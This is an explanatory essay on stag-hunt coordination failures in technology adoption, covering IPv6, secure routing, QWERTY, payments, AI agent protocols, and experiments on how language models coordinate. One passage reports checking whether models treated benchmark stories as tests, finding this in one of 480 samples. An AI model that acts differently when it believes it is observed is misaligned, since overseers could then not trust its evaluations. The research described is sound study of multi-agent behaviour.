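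The chance of leaving an old standard depends on how mistakes are spread among people as well as on the average error rate. Among 100 firms that all deal with one another, with a cost of 4, it takes 40 simultaneous mistakes to leave the old protocol. If every firm errs 4 per cent of the time, the chance of that in any period is about 1 in 10²⁹. If 40 of the firms err 10 per cent of the time and the other 60 never do, the average is still 4 per cent, but the chance falls to 1 in 10⁴⁰.

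## Have real technologies been held back in this way?

The survival of an old technology is a coordination failure only if three things hold: nearly everyone would be better off once nearly everyone had switched, a firm that switches alone loses, and no simpler cause, such as high cost, poor quality or conflicting interests, explains the delay. The two firms in the running example meet all three conditions. If joint adoption brought them a benefit of 5 instead of 10, at the same cost of 6, they would be right not to switch. In both cases, an outsider would see that nobody has adopted.

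Avramopoulos proposed the stag hunt as a model with IPv6 and secure Internet routing in mind. Several organisations measure how far each has spread.

### IPv6

Devices find each other on the Internet by numerical addresses. IPv4, the older version of the Internet Protocol, allows about 4 billion addresses, and the central pool ran out in 2011. Engineers had published a full specification of IPv4's successor, IPv6, in 1998. IPv6 has far more addresses, but the two versions can't communicate directly.

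On 28 March 2026, the share of Google's users reaching it over IPv6 passed half for the first time, according to Ford's *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (2026). APNIC, the body that allocates addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, put the worldwide share of users with IPv6 at 42 per cent in April. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) attributes the gap mainly to weighting, since APNIC counts each country in proportion to its Internet population. IPv6's share of traffic can be much lower than its share of users. It carried only about 10 per cent of the traffic at one large exchange point in Seattle, according to the network engineer Randy Bush in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* (2026).

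The early history of IPv6 looks like a stag hunt. Software makers had no reason to support IPv6 if computers couldn't use it, computer makers had no reason to support it if Internet providers didn't offer it, and providers had no reason to offer it if no computers or software would use it. APNIC's *The IPv6 transition* (2024) contrasts this with address translation, which lets many devices share one IPv4 address. A network could install translation by itself, but the value of IPv6 depended on what others did.

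It is less clear that nearly everyone would gain from universal IPv6. IPv6 was no faster or more secure than IPv4. Its main benefit was more addresses, and sharing made addresses less scarce. Huston (2026), in *IP Addresses Through 2025*, estimates that more than 30 billion devices now share some 3 billion IPv4 addresses. At the end of 2021 an address sold for between $45 and $60, but by January 2026 the average price was $22. People who want any two devices to be able to connect directly lose a lot by keeping IPv4, while people who mostly watch videos barely notice.

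Poor quality and high cost also slowed the adoption of IPv6. One early method of carrying it across the old network failed in 20 to 30 per cent of attempts, and another failed in about 40 per cent. Running both versions on a 3G mobile network made no economic sense because of the extra cost, which 4G removed. Between 2012 and the start of 2018, the share of users with IPv6 rose from 0.5 to 17.4 per cent.

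### What translation does to the game

In *The Hidden Standards War*, a report commissioned by ICANN, the Internet's address and naming authority, Kuerbis and Mueller (2019) studied the incentives of network operators. They argue that an operator that adopts IPv6 must still reach everyone who hasn't, so it runs IPv4 alongside it or translates between the two. Its customers get essentially the same Internet as everyone else's. This removes most of the loss from moving early, but it also removes the pressure on others to follow, and the adopters alone pay for compatibility. They conclude that adoption becomes a coordination game only at the very end, when operators could start to turn IPv4 off.

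On their account, the decision depends mainly on the operator's growth. An operator that stays with IPv4 has to buy more addresses and more sharing equipment as it grows. One that moves to IPv6 pays for deployment and compatibility, but needs fewer IPv4 addresses as its traffic shifts. In their simulations, a company network with 10,000 users and 2 per cent annual growth gains almost nothing by moving, while large and fast-growing mobile networks eventually benefit. India's Reliance Jio, which built a new mobile network on IPv6, fits this pattern.

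An example with ten operators and invented numbers shows how this changes the model. Moving to IPv6 costs each operator 6 and saves a growing operator 7 and a static one 1. Each adopter also gains 3 times the share of the other nine that adopt, because less of its traffic then needs translation. A growing operator therefore gains at least 1 by moving, even if no other operator does, and a static one loses at least 2, even if all the others move. If five of the ten are growing, the only equilibrium is for those five to adopt and the rest not to.

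In this example, half the market has adopted, but there is no coordination failure because the static operators would lose by joining. Half the market had also adopted in the earlier example of four firms with unequal costs, but there all four would have gained from universal adoption. Lasting partial adoption therefore doesn't show whether the holdouts would be better off if everyone adopted.

The value of staying with IPv4 can also change. Kuerbis and Mueller expected that operators moving to IPv6 would need fewer IPv4 addresses and sell the surplus, which would help others stay on IPv4. Address prices have since fallen, which Huston attributes partly to IPv6 and partly to the largest buyers, such as Amazon, having bought what they needed. If IPv4 addresses get cheaper as operators leave, the last holdouts should be harder to move.

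Differences between countries show how much depends on individual operators. The table sets Ford's deployment figures beside Huston's count of IPv4 addresses per person.

| Country | IPv6 deployment, 2026 | IPv4 addresses per person |
|---|---|---|
| France | 73% | 1.26 |
| India | 72% | 0.03 |
| Italy | 17% | 0.93 |
| Spain | 10% | 0.68 |

A scarcity of addresses can explain adoption in India, but not why France is ahead of Spain, because France has more addresses per person. Wealth does not explain the differences in the table either, although Kuerbis and Mueller found that income per head accounted for nearly half of the variation between countries in their data. They also found operators with 80 per cent deployment competing in the same country with operators at zero. Such gaps would be hard to sustain if each operator's payoff depended strongly on matching the others.

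Kuerbis and Mueller forecast that IPv4 and IPv6 will coexist for the next 20 years. In 2024, APNIC projected that IPv6 would reach full adoption in late 2045 if the trend since 2020 continued in a straight line. So far, IPv6 adoption has looked more like a long series of separate investment decisions than a convention that spreads quickly once enough people adopt it. There was mutual waiting in the early years, but the case that it left nearly everyone worse off is weak.

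### Secure routing

Under BGP, networks announce to each other which addresses they can reach, and they take these announcements on trust. A network can announce addresses that belong to someone else, by mistake or to intercept traffic, or it can forge part of the path it announces. Engineers have developed several protections, which have spread at very different rates.

| Protection | How it works | Deployment |
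|---|---|---|
| Origin records | The holder of an address block signs a statement of which network may announce it | 60.3% of IPv4 routes in February 2026, 67% in July |
| Filtering | A network rejects announcements that contradict the records | 26.6% of measurement points in February 2026 |
| Provider records (ASPA) | A network signs a list of its providers, so that others can spot implausible paths | About 0.5% of networks in early 2026, 2.54% in July |
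| Path signing (BGPsec) | Each network on a path signs the announcement before passing it on | None in production as of May 2025 |

The February figures come from APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026), and the earlier figure for provider records comes from APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026). The July figures come from *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes*, by the data company Ipregistry.

Path signing, the successor of the secure version of BGP in Avramopoulos's example, comes closest to a stag hunt. It is useless to a lone adopter because the chain of signatures breaks at the first network that doesn't take part. Huston concludes in the slides *Why is Securing the Internet's Routing System so hard?* that there is little value in deploying path signing anywhere, since it seems unlikely to be deployed everywhere.

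But path signing also puts a heavy computing load on routers, and it doesn't necessarily stop leaks, in which a network passes on a genuine route that it shouldn't. APNIC's *BGPsec* (2025) describes a test of five software routers that support path signing, in which one crashed when it received an announcement from another. The testers knew of no hardware router that supported it. At the time, none of the five regional address registries published the certificates that the routers need.

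The coordination problem may have caused some of these obstacles, since manufacturers have little reason to build a feature that no customer can use yet. This makes the third condition hard to apply. A researcher who finds that a technology failed because nobody sold it still has to ask why nobody did. But the computing load and the leaks would remain even if everyone adopted the technology.

Origin records spread because signing one takes little effort and carries little risk. A record protects its owner only if other networks filter, but the large ones already do. SIDN's *Adoption of RPKI/ROV security protocol progressing very quickly* reports that all backbone providers and major Internet providers filter, and Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* finds that announcements which contradict a record rarely reach more than a third of the Internet. A network that signs today therefore benefits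 without waiting for others to act. Records have covered most IPv4 routes since 1 May 2024, as Madory (2024) reported in *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*. China's coverage rose from 4 to 81 per cent between April and July 2026, after its national registry began publishing records for the big carriers. The long delay and then a jump within four months suggest that effort had not been the main obstacle there. They don't suggest a stag hunt either, because the Chinese networks could have gained by signing earlier whatever their neighbours did.

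Filtering involves a conflict of interests because a network that filters risks dropping legitimate traffic, while part of the benefit goes to the networks behind it, which false announcements no longer reach. A small provider whose carrier filters is already largely protected, so SIDN considers adoption by smaller players less important. Filtering is closer to Pacheco and colleagues' game, where outsiders share the benefit, than to the running example. The 26.6 per cent figure may therefore reflect free riding as well as caution, and small networks that wait for others to filter aren't necessarily making a mistake.

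### The dispute over lock-in

Economists have argued for decades about whether markets get stuck with inferior technologies, and the best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that QWERTY won because of events in the 1880s and 1890s and then became very hard to replace. Typists learned the layout that most offices had, offices bought the layout that most typists knew, and retraining was costly. August Dvorak's rival layout, patented in 1936, never caught on, although US Navy experiments suggested that its extra speed would repay the cost of retraining a typist within ten days of full-time work.

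In 1989 Brian Arthur modelled how a chance early lead can decide a market, and economists took QWERTY as evidence that this had really happened.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged the evidence for the Dvorak keyboard's advantage. They found the Navy study badly designed and pointed out that Dvorak, who stood to gain from the result, was serving in the Navy as an expert on time-and-motion studies. In a 1956 study for the US government, retrained typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, just to regain their old speed. They then improved less than a group that had spent the extra practice time on QWERTY. Later ergonomic studies put the Dvorak keyboard's advantage at a few per cent at most.

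David's own figure also fits a stag hunt badly. If retraining paid for itself in ten days, a large employer could have bought the new machines, retrained its typists and kept the profit without waiting for any other firm. Typists could have left and taken the skill with them, but the employer would have needed to keep them for only ten days to recover the cost of retraining. Today anyone can switch a computer to Dvorak for free and lose only the time it takes to learn. Very few people do, and the simplest explanation is that the gain is small.

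In a 1995 paper, Liebowitz and Margolis separated three claims that people often confuse. History may affect which technology we use without making us worse off. It may leave us with a technology that we regret but that was a reasonable choice given what people knew at the time. Or it may leave us with an inferior technology even though people knew of a better one and could have switched at a reasonable cost. Only the third is a market failure, and they found no convincing example of it. David replied that path dependence, the influence of past events on present outcomes, is a property of a process and can matter without causing inefficiency. That is a fair defence of the concept, but it doesn't support the claim that QWERTY is inferior, which was much of the reason QWERTY became famous.

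Daniel Spulber went further in 2008, arguing that network effects don't normally lock markets in, because small groups of consumers can coordinate directly and firms have a reason to coordinate large groups. A company that owns a better product can advertise it, subsidise the first buyers and earn the money back later. The argument works for keyboards and video recorders, but it is much less convincing for a routing protocol, since nobody owns BGP or could charge for its replacement. If inferior standards do persist through coordination failure, open infrastructure is a better place to look for them than consumer goods.

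### Payment cards and mobile wallets

In studies of a single technology, it is hard to tell whether firms adopt because others did or because the same outside change made adoption attractive to all of them. Two studies of payments get around this by using events that affected some places more than others.

On 8 November 2016, the Indian government cancelled the two highest-value banknotes, which made up 86 per cent of the value of cash in circulation. New notes took months to arrive. In *Shocks and Technology Adoption*, Nicolas Crouzet, Apoorv Gupta and Filippo Mezzanotti (2023) used data from a large provider of mobile wallets, which let shopkeepers take payments by phone. Districts received new notes at different speeds, partly because only certain bank branches, known as currency chests, distributed them. Crouzet and colleagues compared districts that relied more on those branches with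 districts that relied less, which let them separate the effect of losing cash from national trends.

Wallet use rose more where cash was scarcer, and it stayed higher after the cash came back. That alone proves little, because shopkeepers who had learned to use a wallet may simply have kept it. Stronger evidence is that new shopkeepers kept joining in the harder-hit districts after the shortage ended, as one would expect if each shop's benefit grew with the number of other users, although word of mouth could produce something similar. Crouzet and colleagues estimate with a model that adoption would have been 45 per cent lower if the benefit had not grown with the number of users.

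In Mexico, the push came from the customers' side. Between 2009 and 2012, the government gave debit cards to about a million poor households that had been receiving their benefits in savings accounts without cards. The cards reached towns at different times, so Sean Higgins (2024), in *Financial Technology Adoption*, could compare towns before and after their cards arrived with towns that were still waiting.

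Higgins found that small shops responded by installing card terminals, and the number of terminals in corner stores was about 18 per cent higher after two years. Other consumers then had more places to use a card, and the number of them with debit cards rose by 21 per cent, completing the loop between shops and cardholders. Richer customers moved about 13 per cent of their supermarket spending to small shops, whose sales and profits rose.

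Both studies are good evidence that payment systems meet a requirement of the stag hunt, which is that people gain more from adopting when others adopt. Neither shows that these places had been stuck in a worse equilibrium. Even strong complementarity can leave only one equilibrium, as in the example of ten network operators. The Indian study comes closer to showing this, because a temporary shock had a lasting effect, as it would if it had carried some districts past a threshold. In Mexico the households kept their cards, so the lasting change may reflect a lasting cause. In both countries some people had reasons to prefer cash, such as avoiding fees or hiding income from the tax authorities, and universal adoption might not be an improvement for them.

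### Protocols for AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as searching a database or sending a message. Without a shared standard, developers have to write a separate connection for every pairing of an AI application with a tool, so five applications and forty tools would need 200 connections. With a standard, each application and tool would support it once, for a total of 45 implementations.

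Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published such a standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), on 25 November 2024. According to its announcement, Block and Apollo had already integrated MCP, and several makers of programming tools were working on doing so. Anthropic's main competitors soon followed, with OpenAI announcing support on 26 March 2025 and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, doing the same on 9 April. In December 2025, Anthropic handed the protocol to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. By then, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers, which are programs that offer tools through MCP.

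Anthropic released MCP with support in its own desktop application and with ready-made servers for services such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. A developer who wrote a server for a company database could use it with Claude the same day, even if nobody else ever adopted MCP. Writing a server often took only a few hours. The benefit to the first outside adopters therefore outweighed the effort, so universal defection was not an equilibrium after Anthropic's release.

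Network effects still mattered. When OpenAI joined, it gained access to servers that others had written for Claude, and each new application made it more worthwhile to write a server. But these effects help a technology grow once it has started. Anthropic had avoided the usual obstacle to starting by supplying both applications and servers at the beginning, much as a company that owned several of the ten firms could move them all at once.

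Agent2Agent, or A2A, is closer to a stag hunt. Google announced it on 9 April 2025 as a way for agents from different companies to exchange tasks and results. A company that adopts A2A gains nothing when working with other companies' agents until those agents support it too. Google launched it with more than 50 partner companies and transferred it to the Linux Foundation that June. IBM's competing protocol merged into it later the same year, which removed one reason for companies to delay adopting it.

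The partner lists don't show whether companies had been facing a stag hunt. Announcing support takes little effort, and the lists don't record how many agents from different companies actually exchange work. A company can also benefit from A2A without any partner by using it among its own agents. Testing for a stag hunt would require knowing the cost of deploying A2A and the benefit to companies that use it only internally. If that benefit covers the cost, A2A can spread one company at a time, as MCP did.

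## Do AI agents reach the better equilibrium?

AI agents often reach the better equilibrium, but not reliably. Changing their instructions can reverse the result even if the payoffs stay the same. Researchers have studied two kinds of agent. Reinforcement learners start out knowing nothing about the game and adjust their choices to the rewards they get. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, read a description of the game and can choose without practice.

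### Agents that learn by trial and error

In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021), Wang, Beliaev and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a stag hunt in which each agent gets 2 if both hunt and 1 if it forages, whatever the other does. They varied the penalty for hunting alone.

| Payoff for hunting alone | −2 | −6 | −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption threshold | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
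| Average payoff from hunting if the partner chooses at random | 0 | −2 | −4 |

Untrained agents that choose at random hunt about half the time. Hunting then yields an average reward of 0 or less, while foraging yields 1, so both agents learn to forage more often. As each forages more, hunting becomes even less rewarding for the other, and soon neither hunts. This happens even though neither agent is cautious or reasons about its partner. Joint foraging is risk-dominant and, as in the replicator dynamic, has the larger basin of attraction, which includes random play.

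A programmer can prevent this by changing the rewards. Wang and colleagues describe a 2018 method by Peysakhovich and Lerer, in which each agent receives the sum of all the agents' rewards. With a penalty of −6, joint hunting then gives each agent 4, joint foraging gives 2 and a mismatch gives −5. The threshold falls from 0.88 to 0.44, so random play leads to hunting. But someone has to control every agent's rewards, which competing firms are unlikely to allow.

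Wang and colleagues instead let selfish agents give part of their reward to each other during training. Giving always lowers the giver's own reward, so in a one-shot game no agent gives anything in equilibrium, and the equilibria are the same as without gifts. But gifts enlarged the basin of attraction of joint hunting, and in experiments the agents learned to hunt together more often.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to gifts making hunting less risky. Yet an agent receives its partner's gift whether it hunts or forages, so the gift doesn't change which option is better for it. The effect seems to come from the way the agents learn. Suppose the penalty is −6, both agents hunt 80 per cent of the time, and each gives away 10 half the time. Hunting still earns 0.6 less than foraging, so without gifts both would end up foraging. But giving lowers each agent's average payoff by 5, so hunting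 and foraging without giving both earn about 5 more than that average. In Wang and colleagues' model, the probability of choosing an option grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average, multiplied by how often the agent already picks it. Hunting without giving is four times as common as foraging without giving, so its probability grows more. By the time the agents have almost stopped giving, they hunt often enough for hunting to earn more than foraging. In agents that mostly forage, the same effect would make foraging more common.

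Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, pair agents that maximise average reward with simulated humans who feel losses more strongly than gains. The payoffs in their stag hunt are 3 each for hunting stag together, 1 each for hunting hare together, 2 for hunting hare while the other hunts stag, and 0 for hunting stag alone. Stag and hare have equal average payoffs when the other player hunts stag with probability one half, so neither outcome is risk-dominant and the game can't show whether learners drift to the risk-dominant one. One type of simulated human uses Stackelberg reasoning, assuming that the other player will make the best reply to its move. It therefore compares 3 with 1 and picks stag by construction.

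### One decision, with no messages

Language models can be tested on realistic decisions as well as on tables of points. For *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to turn suitable risks from a public catalogue of AI risks into short dilemmas for two parties. The dilemmas include 317 stag hunts, a type of game they associate with the adoption of safe practices. In such a dilemma, both parties do best if both adopt a demanding safeguard, and each does worst if it adopts the safeguard alone.

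Fifteen models read each story twice, once from each party's point of view, and recommended an action each time. The stories gave no numerical payoffs, and the models couldn't exchange messages. On average, the models recommended the risky, mutually better action to both parties in 57 per cent of the stag hunts. Cobben and colleagues then repeated the test with only the payoffs and no story. The table shows six of the models. The mismatches include a few answers that the researchers couldn't interpret as a choice.

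| Model | Both take the risk | Both play safe | Mismatch | Both take the risk, payoffs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 3% | 12% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 8% | 8% | 22% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 70% | 19% | 11% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 42% | 27% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26% | 30% | 44% | 32% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% | 49% | 31% | 37% |
| Average of all tested | 57% | 19% | 24% | 48% |

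Mismatches were more common than joint caution. In about a quarter of cases, one party would have taken the risk alone, the worst result for that party. DeepSeek V3.2 failed mainly because its two recommendations often differed, while Grok 4.1 Fast more often recommended caution to both sides.

Without the story, Llama 3.3 70B went from usually recommending the risky choice to usually avoiding it, while Claude 4.5 Opus made that choice more often. A model's choices in abstract games are therefore a poor guide to what it would recommend in a realistic case. The models rarely seemed to treat the stories as tests. Another model checked their reasoning and found signs of this in only one of 480 stag-hunt samples.

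The difficulty of these stag hunts is less clear. Cobben and colleagues call joint caution the risk-dominant outcome, but the order of payoffs they require doesn't guarantee this. Suppose joint risk-taking pays 10, joint caution 4, caution against a risk-taker 3 and lone risk-taking 2. These payoffs meet their requirements, and a player should take the risk if the chance that the other does is above 0.22. Payoffs of 10, 8, 7 and 0 also meet them, but the threshold is then 0.73. We can't tell from an average over scenarios with unknown thresholds whether the models responded to the size of the risk, and we can't compare that average with the human results, which depend strongly on the threshold.

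### Messages, contracts and a mediator

Cobben and colleagues also tested whether extra information improved the outcomes. They gave six models the same stories with a short addition, such as one of these:

- **Message.** The other party has said that it intends to take the action that is best for both.
- **Contract.** The other party has signed a binding agreement to take that action.
- **Mediator.** A respected independent mediator recommends that the model take that action.

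The mediator raised the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points, from a baseline of 62 per cent, and the contract raised it by 3. These figures pool all six types of game in the study. Cobben and colleagues chart the stag hunts separately but discuss only the pooled effects. The 8-point gain they report for the message is in a different measure, the share of outcomes that are equilibria of any kind, which in a stag hunt includes joint caution.

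Pooling results across games probably hides most of a contract's effect in a stag hunt. If the other party has bound itself to take the risk, the best reply is to take it too, whatever the threshold. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, a driver who knows the other is bound to swerve does best by driving straight on. The contract raised the share of crashes in that game from 6 to 38 per cent, which lowers the average across games.

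The mediator's success is hard to interpret. The added text doesn't include any assurance that the other party received the same advice, which a player in a stag hunt needs to know. The models may have followed the recommendation only because the prompt described the mediator as trustworthy. That would be useful in practice, but it would also lead them to follow a mediator who gave bad advice.

### Newer models may behave differently

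The 57 per cent applies only to the models tested. Companies have since released newer ones, which could do much better or worse. The providers of Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro withdrew those models before Cobben and colleagues could run their repeat tests.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games. In a prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's small models cooperated less with each generation, from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. Google's cooperated more, from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. A firm that updates its agent may therefore change how it treats partners without intending to.

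Affonso found coordination rates between 62 and 85 per cent for all the models, a much narrower range than the 20 to 85 per cent in GT-HarmBench, but the two figures measure different things. Affonso's rate covers six games, only two of which are stag hunts. A pair that always hunts hare together also counts as coordinated, so a high rate doesn't show that models reach the better equilibrium.

### Four agents that must all agree

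El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, had four different models play five rounds of a stag hunt. A model that hunted stag scored 10 if all four did and 0 otherwise, while a model that hunted hare always scored 3. Before choosing, each model sent the others a single word. The prompt gave each model one objective, to maximise its own score.

Theories of equilibrium selection give different predictions for this game, in which C/B is 0.3 and all four players are needed to catch the stag. The global game selects hare because 0.3 is above its cut-off of 0.25, while Harsanyi and Selten's procedure narrowly selects stag because its cut-off is about 0.32.

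When the models could talk to each other, they usually reached the better outcome, with all four hunting stag in 77 per cent of rounds. El Mir and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on the same game by Madmoun and Lahlou, in which the rate was 0 per cent without messages and 96.7 per cent with them. Aumann's objection to such talk doesn't apply here, because a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the others do.

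El Mir and colleagues then limited whose messages each model could see. Some prompts described the limits and others didn't mention them. The table shows the share of rounds in which all four hunted stag.

| | Every word visible to all | Only two neighbours' words | Only one central player's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt describes who sees what | 70% | 5% | 0% |
| Prompt doesn't mention it | 100% | 100% | 80% |

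The paper concludes that cooperation fails because the models reason about hidden information, not because they lack it. The experiment doesn't fully support this, since the two sets of prompts also differed in other ways. The prompts that described the limits also asked the models to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate, a strong hint that it might not be. The other prompts left out the number of players and hid the unseen players' past choices as well as their words.

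Such details matter a lot even when everyone sees every word. In that column, the unmentioned version apparently differed from the ordinary game only in saying "a group of players" instead of giving their number. Yet all four hunted stag in every round, compared with 77 per cent in the ordinary game. None of the theories of equilibrium selection predicts that this change of wording would matter.

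### Ten copies of one model

In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, play a stag hunt for 20 rounds. In each round, hare paid a sure 12, and stag paid 20 only if all ten copies chose it. C/B is therefore 0.6, as in the running example, but the requirement that everyone choose stag is much stricter. A player who expects the others to choose independently should choose stag only if it is at least about 94 per cent sure that each of them will.

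The agents couldn't talk to each other. After each round they learned whether the hunt had succeeded and how many agents had hunted hare, and some could also see the past choices of particular others. Ilami and Heydari call the results close to optimal whether or not agents could see those individual choices. They measure the results by total payoff, counting later rounds slightly less.

| Condition | Total payoff |
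|---|---|
| All ten hunt stag in every round | 2,566 |
| Agents see everyone's past choices | 2,408 |
| Agents see only the group result | 2,082 |
| All ten hunt hare in every round | 1,540 |

Groups without the extra information earned only about half of the possible gain over hunting hare, so "close to optimal" overstates their results. The difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant. In head-to-head comparisons, groups without the extra information did slightly better than groups with it more often than not, but their average was lower, which suggests that a few groups failed badly while most succeeded.

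Even so, these agents did far better than the people in Van Huyck and colleagues' large groups, most of whom ended up at the lowest effort. The prompt helped by telling the agents that everyone earns "far more" when the group coordinates on stag. Ilami and Heydari required all ten agents to choose stag because the model coordinated trivially when fewer were needed. The result shows that this model can coordinate without messages under a strict requirement, but not that other models would do so with a neutral prompt.

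### When the others seem to defect

Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, tested how models respond when some members of their group appear to hunt hare. Groups of two to five copies of the same model spoke in turn, and each saw the earlier speakers' reports. A successful hunt paid 4 to each stag hunter, a failed hunt paid 0, and hare always paid 2. The experimenters secretly inverted some members' choices, so if one of these members chose stag, the group was told it had chosen hare, with an invented reason. The inverted choice also counted towards the result.

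In groups of five that needed three stag hunters, the results were as follows.

| Members with inverted choices | Original choices would have succeeded | Hunt actually succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 97% | 97% |
| Four of five | 78% | 12% |

Most of the collapse came directly from the experimenters' changes to the models' choices. If all five models choose stag and the experimenters invert four of the choices, only one stag hunter remains. The models whose choices the experimenters left alone became more cautious, but only gradually.

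Liu and colleagues compared these models' choices with a threshold rule like the one for two firms. A player following the rule treats the share of stag reports so far as the chance that each other member will hunt stag, and hunts stag if that makes success likely enough. In a group of five that needs three stag hunters, the share must be at least about 39 per cent. Three versions of the rule matched between 83 and 85 per cent of 2,852 choices. Llama 3.1 8B's choices matched about 62 per cent of the time and depended less clearly on the reports.

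The prompt makes this much weaker evidence that language models weigh the risk as game theory recommends. It gave each agent the goal to "help the group coordinate on the best equilibrium", and an agent with that goal isn't playing the game that the payoffs describe. In a group of two, a selfish agent should hunt stag if the chance that its partner does is above 0.5. An agent that cares equally about both payoffs should do so above 0.25, because hunting stag also raises the payoff of a partner who hunts stag. A high match rate is also less informative when most choices are stag, since a rule that always predicted stag would match most of them too.

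A better sign that the models responded to one another, as adopters should, is that they hunted stag more often after seeing more stag reports. Their chance of choosing stag was about 50 percentage points higher when all the reports were of stag than when none were. This experiment can't show whether an agent told to protect one firm's budget would take the same risks.

### Why copies coordinate more easily

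Both Liu et al. and Ilami and Heydari used groups of identical models, and the main GT-HarmBench results come from a model paired with itself. Copies of one model with the same instructions tend to choose alike, which makes a mismatch less likely and can make the results misleading. For example, if one model always takes the risk and another always plays safe, pairing each with itself produces the better outcome half the time on average and no mismatches, but pairing them with each other always produces a mismatch.

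Cobben and colleagues estimated the effect of mixing different models by combining their recommendations. The better outcome in stag hunts became 6.7 points less common on average. Most of the loss fell on the models that had done best when playing copies of themselves. Gemini 3 Flash lost about 22 points, while DeepSeek V3.2 gained 11 because its new partners chose the risky option more often than it did.

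The effect is modest for pairs, but it should grow with the size of the group when everyone must adopt. If each of ten agents adopts 90 per cent of the time and they choose independently, all ten adopt only 35 per cent of the time. If they are copies that always make the same choice, all ten adopt 90 per cent of the time. Different firms will often use different models, with different instructions and budgets, so experiments with copies probably overstate how easily their agents would coordinate. Firms that all rely on the same model would be closer to the experiments, but if that model is cautious, their agents could all defect.

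### Conventions and committed minorities

Ilami and Heydari cite a 2025 study by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, which found that shared conventions and collective biases can also emerge in groups of language models. But agreeing on a name or a format is pure coordination, so the study doesn't show that models would give up a safe old technology for a better one.

El Mir and colleagues' experiment comes closer, because some of its players were committed to hare. In one version, a scripted player always sent the message "stag" and then hunted hare, which made success impossible because all four players were needed. The other three hunted stag 98 per cent of the time in the first round, when they trusted the message, and 43 per cent in the second.

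After the betrayal, Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hare for good and earned about 2.4 per round. Qwen and Llama usually kept returning to stag and earned about 0.45, although hare would have earned them 3. In one fifth-round trace, Qwen wrote that the same player had hunted hare despite similar promises in earlier rounds, but it chose stag again because the others' words sounded cooperative. When the scripted player hunted hare only half the time, all four still hunted stag in 12 per cent of rounds.

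Models like Qwen behaved much like a committed minority of adopters, but they could not have succeeded in this experiment because the scripted player would never have joined them, however long they persisted. To test whether persistent adopters can convert a group of language models, researchers would have to let all the other players change their choices and allow adoption to succeed without every player.

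## What moves a group from defection to adoption?

The most persistent language models kept taking losses to convert others, but few firms would do the same. A promoter of a better standard therefore has to change what firms expect of one another or what they stand to lose. Talk changes only expectations, so universal adoption and universal defection both remain equilibria. Insurance, pledges and subsidies change the game, and under some of them universal defection is no longer an equilibrium.

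### Talking first

In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues let players send non-binding messages about what they intended to do before they chose. The safe choice paid 800 whatever the partner did, joint risk-taking paid 1,000 each, and taking the risk alone paid nothing, so the risk was worth taking only if the chance that the partner would take it too was above 0.8. Without messages, virtually no pairs reached the better outcome. When one player could send a message, 53 per cent did, and when both could, 90 per cent did.

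These figures come from the second half of each session. In the first eleven rounds, one-way messages brought 65 per cent of pairs to the better outcome, so their effect weakened with experience (Charness 1998, *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*).

Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, attributes the gap between one-way and two-way messages to reassurance. A player who sends a message and hears nothing back still doubts the other player.

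Aumann objected that a player who plans to defect would send the same message. His objection is weaker in Cooper and colleagues' game because, as in the running example, a defector gains nothing from the other player's cooperation. Crawford nevertheless thinks Aumann's logic seems to extend to such games, presumably because a player with no reason to lie has no reason to tell the truth either.

Small changes to the example strengthen the objection or remove it. Suppose that a firm that stays on the old protocol gains 1 in extra sales while its rival struggles alone on the new one. A firm that plans to stay would then announce that it will adopt, to get its rival to move. Now suppose instead that the old protocol fails once either firm leaves. A firm that plans to stay would lose 6 if its rival moved, so it would honestly announce that it is staying. Its rival could therefore believe an announcement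 that the firm will adopt.

Two experiments tested games in which a defector does gain. *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 2001) used two-way messages, and Charness used one-way messages on paper. The table shows how often players took the risk.

| Game | Does a safe player gain if the partner takes the risk? | Threshold | No messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
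| Clark and colleagues, repeat of the 800/1,000 game | No | 0.80 | – | 77% |
| Clark and colleagues, new game | Yes | 0.88 | 19% | 42% |
| Charness, message before choice | Yes | 0.67 to 0.88 | 35% | 91% |
| Charness, choice before message | Yes | 0.67 to 0.88 | 35% | 47% |

Players in Clark and colleagues' two games announced the risky choice 85 and 81 per cent of the time. But when both players had announced it, they followed through 96 per cent of the time in the first game and 50 per cent in the second. The second game also had a higher threshold, which could explain part of the drop. Charness's results make that explanation less likely, since his players took the risk about equally often at all three of his thresholds.

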